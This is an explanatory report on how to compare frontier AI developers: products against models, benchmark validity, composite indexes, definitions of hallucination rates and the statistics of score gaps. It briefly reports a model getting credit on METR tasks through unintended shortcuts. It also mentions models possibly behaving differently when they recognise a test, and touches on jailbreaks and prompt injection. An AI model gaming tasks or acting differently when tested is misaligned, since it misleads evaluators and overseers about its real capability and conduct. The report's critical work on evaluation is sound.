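# Evidence needed to compare frontier language model developers on usability, capability and safety

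## What it means to say one developer is better than another

Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. They read and write text, and increasingly they also operate software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies train them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Customers, journalists, regulators and the developers themselves often rank these companies against one another, mostly on how capable, easy to use or safe their models are. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called its new model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", ranking it first on two separate qualities. (An aligned model is, roughly, one whose conduct matches what its developers and users intend.) The claim may well be true, but nobody can check it without knowing exactly which things it compares, on what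 quality and under what conditions.

### Developers, models and products

A developer is the company that trains and offers a family of models. A model is one trained network with a particular set of weights (learned numbers). The harness is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry after mistakes. A configuration is the exact setup a tester ran: the model version, the reasoning effort (how much computation the model may spend before it answers), the system prompt (its standing instructions), the tools, the harness and the safeguards. A product is what people use: one or more models plus a harness, an interface, default settings, a price and safeguards.

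Company names and model names blur these levels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products, released in June 2026, that used the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 also came with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for misuse. When they flagged a request, for example about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. Anyone who reports a cybersecurity score for "Fable 5" therefore has to say which model produced the answers. Anthropic kept the pairing in its November update, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

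*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that testing only the bare model will become less practical, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside and the parts may be hard to separate. It also argues that such tests will become less informative, because people use the whole system. But if the whole system can search the web, a test of what it remembers becomes a test of how well it searches.

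### Why results do not carry over by themselves

A test of a model is some evidence about a product built on it, but how much depends on a premise that people rarely state. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks of Microsoft, 2026) argues that a product may inherit a model's risk without automatically inheriting the safety conclusion that testers drew about the model. It uses the term "evidence transfer" for the argument needed to apply a test result to a different target. That argument has to set out what stayed the same between the tested system and the target, what changed, and why the changes do not invalidate the result. A product may be less safe or safer than the model's test results suggest. A model's resistance to prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, does not establish that an assistant with access to company email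 will keep secrets. On the other hand, strict access controls may make some of the model's failures harmless.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula B = f(M, S, C) to describe how the behaviour B that people see depends on the model M, the scaffolding S (the paper's term for the harness and interface) and the context C, which covers the users, the kind of task and the oversight. The paper's example is a medical assistant asked about a drug interaction. One version passes the question straight to the model and returns the first answer. Another makes the same model ask about medical history, medication and allergies before answering. Both versions use the same weights, so testing the weights alone could not distinguish them.

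A small experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that a harness (the scaffolding around a model) can help some models more than others, so a ranking of models may not hold for products. They collected 180 transcripts from three frontier models under four kinds of scaffolding. Coders who did not know which scaffolding was in use scored how well each answer helped a user check it. The same verification prompt raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. With only three models and one property, the experiment cannot show how often rankings change, but its results mean that a claim that a harness helps every model equally needs its own evidence.

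Several sound studies can still lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Reynolds (2026) gives a hypothetical example from legal research in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. In one study, a model answers 90% of questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a tool that searches a database. Both results can be true while many of the reviewed memos are wrong. If the tool overlooks a controlling case on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, a fifth of the final memos will be wrong. Reynolds also cites a similar real case, an evaluation of legal research products that vendors had advertised as free of hallucination (invented content) because they drew on trusted databases. The evaluators found hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

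A subtler failure can occur even where two studies cover the same systems and the same tasks. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether the defect is still there after a lawyer's review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B), summing over the possible values of D.

One study may supply P(D | B), the chance of a defect given the score, and another may supply P(Z | D), the chance that a defect survives review, averaged over all systems. But the formula requires P(Z | D, B), the chance that a defect survives review for a system with that score. P(Z | D) and P(Z | D, B) differ in Reynolds' example, where strong systems mostly fail by leaving out a case, which reviewers tend to miss, and weak systems mostly fail by inventing citations, which reviewers catch.

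Applying the overall catch rate to each system can reverse their ranking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the strong system produces 100 defective drafts in a thousand and reviewers catch 75, while the weak system produces 200 in a thousand and reviewers catch 195. Overall, reviewers catch 270 of 300, or 90%. At that rate, we would expect them to miss 10 defective drafts from the strong system and 20 from the weak one, but they actually miss 25 and 5.

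### Usability, capability and safety

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines usability in *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people reach their goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort or money they use relative to the results, and satisfaction is how far the experience meets their needs and expectations. ISO adds that usability is an outcome of use and "not an attribute of a product", so a claim that A's assistant is easier to use than B's needs to specify the users and the task. A programmer at a command line and a retired teacher planning a trip could correctly rank the same two products in opposite orders.

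Capability is what a system can do with a stated amount of effort. The effort must be stated because results often keep improving as testers put in more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking skill by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top budget. Drawing out a model's strongest performance is called elicitation. A low score after little elicitation may reflect the tester's limited effort more than the model's capability.

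Safety covers at least three things: how the model behaves, how well its safeguards resist misuse, and what the company does. Anthropic reported on them separately when it launched Fable 5. Its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic inferred the same for Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use a model as if its safeguards were absent, although the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days to help it detect attacks. All of this is Anthropic's own account. Evidence about one part of safety reveals little about the others, since a well-behaved model can have weak safeguards or come from a careless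 company.

These qualities also conflict with each other. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A novelist might never notice, but a biologist would, because the older model initially handled most requests about biology and chemistry. The classifiers strengthen a claim about safety but weaken a claim about usability, more for some users than for others.

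Capability and safety are also linked. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes a common method in which a developer judges a new model's risk acceptable because the model is broadly less capable than one already judged safe. This is sensible for a release decision, but in a ranking it means that a developer can come out as "safer" simply by having weaker models. Whoever publishes the ranking should state whether having weaker models counts as being safer.

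### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a result supports the conclusion drawn from it. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure, and external validity concerns whether the result holds outside the test. OpenAI's playbook describes a validity problem in an evaluation by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model could complete at a given success rate, at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes through shortcuts the task designers had not intended. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

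A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. Suppose a model answers 81 questions out of 100 correctly on Monday and 77 on Tuesday, with nothing changed. A rival that scores 79 on a single run can't be ranked above or below it on these results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice on this from government AI institutes in ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU. They recommend several trials per question, and note that answers can vary even when the randomness setting is zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. They also warn that the same model may have materially different capabilities when served by different providers, so a tester should record which provider served it.

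A reliable test can still be invalid. If GPT-5.4 had used the same shortcuts on every run, METR could have repeated its first estimate many times and got 13 hours each time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used, rather than a fixed property of the test. A biology exam might be good evidence of what a model knows about biology but poor evidence of whether it could help somebody in a laboratory. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) similarly recommends limiting safety claims to the qualities for which there is evidence of validity.

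### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook on third-party evaluations is a useful attempt to separate three kinds of claim and match each to a kind of test.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What evaluators should report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: a system can do a type of task when testers try to draw out its best | The strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness and tools; elicitation guidance; effort, tokens, cost and time; why the setup is a credible proxy for the capability |
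| Controlled comparison: system A outperforms system B under a shared setup | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen beforehand | Tasks, tools, scoring and harness; budget, token efficiency and cost; known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: a system's safeguards are sufficient against a defined attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary | The behaviour under test; the safeguard configuration; the attack strategy and harness; the effort allowed |

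OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for distortions such as leaked test questions. For anyone ranking developers, the most important part of its advice is to separate strong elicitation from controlled comparison, because the two can give very different numbers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games in a standard harness, and 99.9% in a harness using context-management features that OpenAI designed for it. Both figures are legitimate, but it would be wrong to compare one developer's best-setup score with another's standard score. If evaluators compare systems under separately optimised setups, OpenAI advises them to label the result as a system-to-system or strong-elicitation comparison.

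OpenAI is one of the companies under comparison, and some of its advice favours its own tools. It suggests Codex CLI, its open-source coding harness, as a possible shared harness for coding agents. Anyone can inspect that software, but a rival could fairly ask whether its models do as well in it as they would in another harness. The central distinction does not rest on OpenAI's advice alone, however, because the government institutes draw a similar one. They say that scoring should always be the same for every model, while prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

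The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment and propensity, meaning how often a model behaves in a certain way rather than whether it can. OpenAI explains in a footnote that more work is needed on how the harness affects such tests. The table therefore gives no method for evaluating one of the main things people mean when they call a model safe.

### Taking apart "developer A is safer than developer B"

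The sentence can stand for any of these claims, and probably for others:

1. In the same situations, A's models deceive people or exceed their authority less often than B's.
2. An attacker with given skill, time and money is less likely to get dangerous help past A's safeguards.
3. Without safeguards, A's models would add less to what a novice could do towards a serious harm.
4. For the same amount and kind of use, A's products are involved in fewer serious harms.
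5. A tests more thoroughly before release, gives outsiders more access and acts faster when something goes wrong.

The claim about conduct requires controlled tests that put both developers' models in the same scenarios, with the same tools and permissions, enough times to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. The main worry is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

The relevant evidence for comparing safeguards is attack testing with equal resources on both sides. Palia and colleagues note that the failure rate depends on the attacker's knowledge, strategy and number of attempts. Anthropic's thousand hours without a universal jailbreak are evidence about Fable 5, but they cannot show that its safeguards are better than those of a competitor whose attackers had different skills or incentives.

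Uplift is the difference that access to a model makes to novices attempting a dangerous task. The Frontier Model Forum describes simulations in which testers compare how well novices complete the key steps of such a task with and without a model. A developer with a weak model that answers every request could do well on this measure, because the model would give novices little help, but do badly on safeguards.

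Measuring harm in actual use requires incident records and some measure of exposure. If a company has a hundred times as many users as its rival, ten reported incidents may indicate a lower rate of harm or just less complete reporting. Palia and colleagues make a related distinction between discovery and prevalence. One verified failure proves that a problem can happen, and may be reason enough to fix it, but doesn't show how often it happens.

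Disclosures, outside audits and grades from some organisations provide evidence of a company's practices. They can establish that a company ran a test or kept a promise, but this alone does not show that its models are less harmful as a result.

If A leads on all five claims, the original sentence is reasonable. If the results are mixed, someone has to make a judgment that can't be settled by measurement about how much a rare catastrophic misuse should weigh against frequent small deceptions.

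### From models to a developer

Claims about company practice apply to a developer directly. Most other evidence is about particular configurations, and each developer offers many. Combining those results into one verdict on the company requires a rule for which models to count and how much weight to give each.

Suppose developer A's flagship model fails a safety test on 1% of requests and its cheap model on 6%, while developer B's flagship fails on 2% and its cheap model on 3%. A is safer if we compare flagships, but B is safer if we compare each developer's least safe model. We could also weight each model by its use, but an outsider would then need to know how requests are split between the models. If a share p of each developer's requests goes to its cheap model, A's average failure rate is 1 + 5p percent and B's is 2 + p percent, so A is safer only when p is below a quarter.

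The right rule depends on the purpose of the comparison. A firm choosing a model for difficult engineering work has good reason to look at flagships. Someone concerned about the public should weight each model by how much it is used. Someone concerned about a determined attacker should look closely at the model with the weakest safeguards, because the attacker can choose that one.

Anyone comparing developers must also choose whether to count restricted models. Mythos 5 was available only to approved users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners. A comparison of usability for ordinary customers can leave out such versions, but a comparison of the danger that a company's technology could pose must include them because they have the fewest safeguards.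 It must also include models that a company has built but not released, which outsiders may be unable to test, leaving them to rely on what the company discloses.

Finally, the verdict should include a date. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to it on 12 June, after the US government ordered it to. A ranking from 10 June was therefore out of date two days later for someone choosing a product.

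## Capability benchmarks: what scores measure and how precisely

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Claims that one developer's models are more capable than another's are usually based on benchmark scores, which often differ by only a few points. How much such a gap means depends on what the tasks measure and how much the scores would change if someone reran the test or wrote new questions of the same kind.

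### From answers to a score

GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, shows the usual procedure. The tester sends the model each problem, and a program picks the final number out of the reply. The score is the percentage of these numbers that match the stored answers. Even in this simple case, the tester has to decide how to word the instructions, whether to allow a calculator and whether "1,250" matches "1250".

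Longer answers need other scoring methods. Testers can give partial credit, run code the model wrote to see if it works, or ask human experts or another AI model to grade the answer.

A model that guesses blindly on a multiple-choice test still gets some answers right. A common correction subtracts the chance score c from the raw score s and divides the result by 1 − c, giving (s − c) / (1 − c). A raw score of 60% becomes 20% if each question has two options, and about 56% if each has ten.

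The way a benchmark averages its subjects can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A gets 90% of law questions and 60% of physics questions right, while model B gets 70% and 75%. If the two subjects count equally, A scores higher, by 75% to 72.5%. If the test contains 100 law questions and 400 physics questions and every question counts equally, B scores higher, by 74% to 66%.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

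A correctly computed score can still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the quality it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark designers had dealt with this problem. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts then checked those by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the experts recorded what quality the designers wanted to measure, what tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed based on the results.

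About 22% of the papers did not define the quality they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions in the rest to be contested, such as those of "harmlessness", so only about four in ten papers offered a widely agreed definition. Just over half of all the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the papers a reader can't tell whether a small gap between two models is due to chance.

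These percentages are approximate. When second reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, their agreement with the first reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are prominent in developers' announcements.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts and tried it out on GSM8K.

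| Recommendation | How GSM8K fared |
|---|---|
| Define the quality | Its designers named both the quality (informal reasoning) and the task (problems using basic arithmetic). The reviewers would also measure how much of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension. |
| Measure only that quality | The designers gave their model a calculator, so that arithmetic slips would not count as bad reasoning. The reviewers would build this into the test, so that every model gets the same help. |
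| Use representative tasks | The question writers worked from varied prompts, and people checked the results. The reviewers would add reworded versions of the questions. |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The designers wrote the questions from scratch. |
| Prepare for contamination (test material in the training data) | The reviewers would keep some questions secret and add a marker string that helps developers filter the test out of their training data. |
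| Compare models statistically | The designers used a large sample and reported the spread over several runs. |
| Analyse the errors | The designers did not do this, though later researchers did. |
| Justify the test's validity | The designers explained how their questions improved on earlier sets. The reviewers would also ask how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general. |

The reviewers concluded that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths but were more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

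The choice of questions can narrow what a score measures in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American maths contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

### Looking for abilities in the scores themselves

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a statistical check instead of a checklist, which depends on designers' arguments about their own tests. Scores on two tests of mathematical ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. If all the tests correlate equally well with one another, the scores give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

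Kearns compared the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The models tended to rank in a similar order on each task, with an average correlation of 0.64 between pairs of tasks. The highest correlation, 0.93, was between two tasks that both involve recalling the attributes of listed objects.

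Psychologists often analyse results like these with a factor model,

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one model's scores, f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, L gives how strongly each test draws on each ability, and e is error peculiar to each test. When Kearns fitted this to the data, a single ability accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. It also tracked the number of parameters in each model, which is a measure of size. Earlier researchers had found something similar and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns thinks it is largely a stand-in for size.

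The proposed alternative, the structured capabilities model, assumes that each ability depends on model size (f = w log n + ε, where n is the number of parameters, w is a set of fitted weights and ε is the part that size does not explain). It also assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. Three abilities then account for most of the shared variation, at 41%, 36% and 14%. Roughly, the first covers simple counting and parsing, the second reasoning and an intuitive grasp of meaning, and the third keeping track of things over many steps.

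The evidence for this model is mixed. Adding size improved two standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters, but slightly worsened several others. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve without size, the three main abilities came out at 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with size. So the curve, rather than the size term, seems to have split the dominant ability.

Kearns also estimated abilities from 18 of the parts and used them to predict the highest scores on the nineteenth, repeating this for each part. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The method is also hard to apply to frontier models because their developers seldom publish parameter counts. Checking whether related tests agree is still useful, but Kearns's version can't yet show whether one company's models reason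 better than another's.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most attempts to sum up frontier models use a composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which drew on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The underlying method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers helped to write. This connection is relevant when comparing Google with other developers, although the index is Epoch's own independent product.

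Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams:

performance(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of model m (its ECI score), D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is that benchmark's slope. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A benchmark hardly separates models whose capabilities are far above or far below its difficulty, because they all score near 100% or near 0%.

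Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the known scores. It can therefore compare two models scored on different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. Each model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within a week, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that it roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI therefore had a clear lead on this index in late 2026.

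Smaller gaps need to be read alongside the uncertainty in the scores. For each score, Epoch AI publishes a range that it considers 90% likely to contain the true value. In its summer 2026 data, Fable 5 scores 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4). By the formula, this 1.4-point gap corresponds to about 7 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about 3 on one as shallow as WeirdML, if both models are near the benchmark's difficulty level. But the ranges overlap so much that these scores do not establish which model is ahead.

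A model's score can also change when Epoch AI adds results for other models, because it fits all the results jointly. Anyone comparing two models should therefore use scores from the same day. Epoch acknowledges that problems with its inputs affect the index. Developers may report only flattering results, which Epoch counters by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. They may also optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which is harder to correct. The benchmarks also vary in quality. In a batch of eight reviews described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four.

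### When uneven abilities become one number

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 164. Epoch also calculates versions of the index for particular fields, on the same scale. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A software company that picked the overall leader would have chosen the model that scored lower on software engineering.

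A different index can also produce a different leader. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also from September, reports an index score of 61 for the OpenAI model, five points below Fable 5.1. The two indexes can disagree without either containing an error, because they include different tests and weight them differently. There is no neutral way to decide how much mathematics should count relative to programming.

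A single capability score makes sense only if a model's abilities are related. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of the data behind the ECI, one component captured about half of the variation in scores, and every benchmark contributed to it in the same direction. A much weaker second component was high for models that did well at operating software but relatively badly at vision and advanced maths. The five models highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. This second component was only borderline significant, and the models are now old, but a single score would hide this kind of difference between developers.

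The analysis offers two explanations for the main component. On the "deep" view, a single underlying ability drives performance, so improving it helps with every task. On the "contingent" view, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. The second component slightly supports the contingent view, since Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. If that view is right, a high overall score is weaker evidence of ability on a task that no benchmark covers and no developer has worked on.

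The models in such datasets also range from weak to very strong. Over a range that wide, general capability will explain most differences between models, much as age explains most of the difference in reading ability between pupils aged six and sixteen. The flagship models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have similar general scores, so their particular strengths matter more to somebody choosing between them.

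### Tests built from paid work

One response to these problems is to test models on work that people are paid to do, rather than infer their usefulness from exam questions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent in the paper did so on 2.5% of projects. In its November 2026 announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

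A result like this is easier to interpret than an ECI score because it refers to work that a client might accept. But people have to judge the finished work, and their standards may vary. Freelance projects also differ from a lot of ordinary employment in having a clear brief and a finished product.

Epoch tested models on its own work. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% of the available points. In the November round, Hong found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the ECI. However, a test with only 11 tasks can't separate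 close competitors. If a model's scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the margin for 95% confidence would be larger.

A benchmark's choice of tasks also reflects a judgment about which work matters. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, created GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise OpenAI's GDPval and another broad test for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They argue that anyone tracking frontier models should concentrate on the fields where those models will make the most difference, and they deliberately leave out government and real estate. This is sensible for an investor who wants to know where expensive models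 will be worth the money, but a city council choosing an assistant for its planning office would learn more from one of the broader tests.

### When a developer scores its rival

Another common difficulty is that developers publish scores for their competitors' models, as Anthropic did for GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index. The publisher chooses which benchmarks and rival models to include, and it may know much better how to get good work out of its own model than a rival's. It might run the rival's model itself, or copy a score that came from a different harness. The 20-point gap Anthropic reported is too wide to be luck on any reasonable number of projects, but readers still need to know whether both models had equivalent tools, effort and instructions. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra only days later, so the table soon compared Anthropic's newest model with OpenAI's previous one.

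OpenAI has published similar comparisons. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenAI compared its model with Opus 5 and not Fable 5.1, which scored higher than Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis' coding index that month. It may have had an innocent reason, such as the lack of a published score for Fable 5.1. The figures support at most a claim about GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 on that test.

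The best remedy is for an independent tester to run both models under conditions announced in advance. Failing that, a developer can let its competitor check the setup before publication. It can also release the records of individual attempts, so that outsiders can see whether the competitor's model failed at the task itself or had trouble using the tools.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

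Sometimes the scores are accurate and the name of the measure misleads. Artificial Analysis has a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, from which it calculates a "hallucination rate". Most people would take this to be the share of answers that a model makes up. In fact it measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the correct answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer)

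The hallucination rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly. If model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 20 of the other 40, its rate is 50%. If model B answers 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 32 of the other 80, its rate is 40%. B has the lower hallucination rate even though it gives more wrong answers.

The hallucination rate is still useful because it measures how often a model gives a false answer, rather than declining to answer, when it doesn't get a question right. To work out how often users will get false answers, we also need the model's accuracy. If a is the share of questions the model gets right and h is its hallucination rate, the share of all questions it answers falsely is h(1 − a).

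Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. It also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the same test, so one of the most knowledgeable models available also usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer. In late October, the firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

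Some of these comparisons hold despite the problem with the definition. Even if Gemini 4 Carbon answered no questions correctly, it would give false answers to only 11% of them. GPT-6.2 Astra would need an accuracy above 81% to give fewer (0.59 × 0.19 is about 0.11), and a higher one still if Carbon answered any correctly. The comparison between GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% and Opus 5.5's 50% is much less reliable. If Opus 5.5 answered half of the questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give fewer false answers once its accuracy passed about 58%. The effort settings also differ, which could explain part of the gap between Carbon and the others.

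Fable 5's scores can also partly reflect the performance of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5 passes flagged requests to it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index. Most of these were scientific questions, and some came from AA-Omniscience.

### How large a lead has to be

Suppose that A completes 74% of the 500 tasks in a benchmark and B completes 71%. A standard error describes how much a result would typically vary by chance, and as a rule of thumb a gap should be about twice its standard error before we rule out luck. If A and B had each faced a separate random sample of 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be

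√(0.74 × 0.26 / 500 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 500) ≈ 2.8 percentage points.

The lead of 3 points would then be only about one standard error, and the true difference could plausibly range from B ahead by 2.5 points to A ahead by 8.5. OpenAI's lead of 2.4 points on OSWorld 2.0 would be no more convincing on a test of this size.

Normally, though, both models attempt the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison. On most tasks, both models succeed or both fail, and those results don't show which is better. Suppose the results were as follows.

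| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 337 | 33 |
| A fails | 18 | 112 |

The models had different outcomes on only 51 tasks, about 10% of the total. If d is that share and g is the gap between the two scores, the standard error of a paired comparison is √((d − g²) / 500), or about 1.4 points. The plausible range for A's lead is now 0.2 to 5.8 points, so the same 3 points are just enough to suggest a real difference. Outsiders can do this calculation only if they have both models' results on every task, which is a strong reason for testers to publish those results and not just overall percentages.

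Running the test several times also reduces the error, but only up to a point. If A always succeeds on 60% of the tasks, always fails on 12% and has an even chance on the remaining 28%, its average is again 74%, and the standard error of its score from one run is about 2 points. Ten runs bring this down to 1.6, and a thousand would hardly improve on that, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether these 500 tasks represent others of the same kind, and only more tasks can reduce it. Ten runs are much more useful for measuring how A does on these particular tasks, since they cut the error from 1.2 points to 0.4.

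Publishing only the best of several runs also inflates a score. If A's developer ran the test ten times and did this, the score would be too high by about 1.8 points on average, which is more than half of the lead in this example. Testers should therefore report the number of runs and their average score.

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test may ask five questions about each passage, and a coding test may take many tasks from the same piece of software. A model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several of its questions wrong. If tasks come in groups of size k and the correlation within a group is r, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. With 100 passages, five questions on each and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, so the 500 questions carry about as much information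 as 167 independent ones. If the differences between A and B are correlated to the same degree, the standard error of the paired comparison rises from 1.4 points to about 2.5, and A's lead is no longer distinguishable from luck.

Finally, comparing many models produces some false leads by chance. Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and we accepted any gap that luck would produce less than 5% of the time, we should expect to declare about two false winners. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.1% for each pair. In the paired example, A would then need a lead of about 4.6 points instead of 2.8. The same problem arises when a developer tests its model on 20 benchmarks and announces only the three where it came first. Testers can avoid much of this problem by specifying in advance the models, the benchmark and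 the size of lead that would count.

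## Contaminated, faulty and exploited tests

More questions and runs make a score more precise, but they don't correct it if the model had already seen the answers, the marking is wrong, or the model got credit through a trick. These problems can affect one developer's models much more than another's, so they can change the order of a ranking as well as inflate its scores.

### How test material reaches a model

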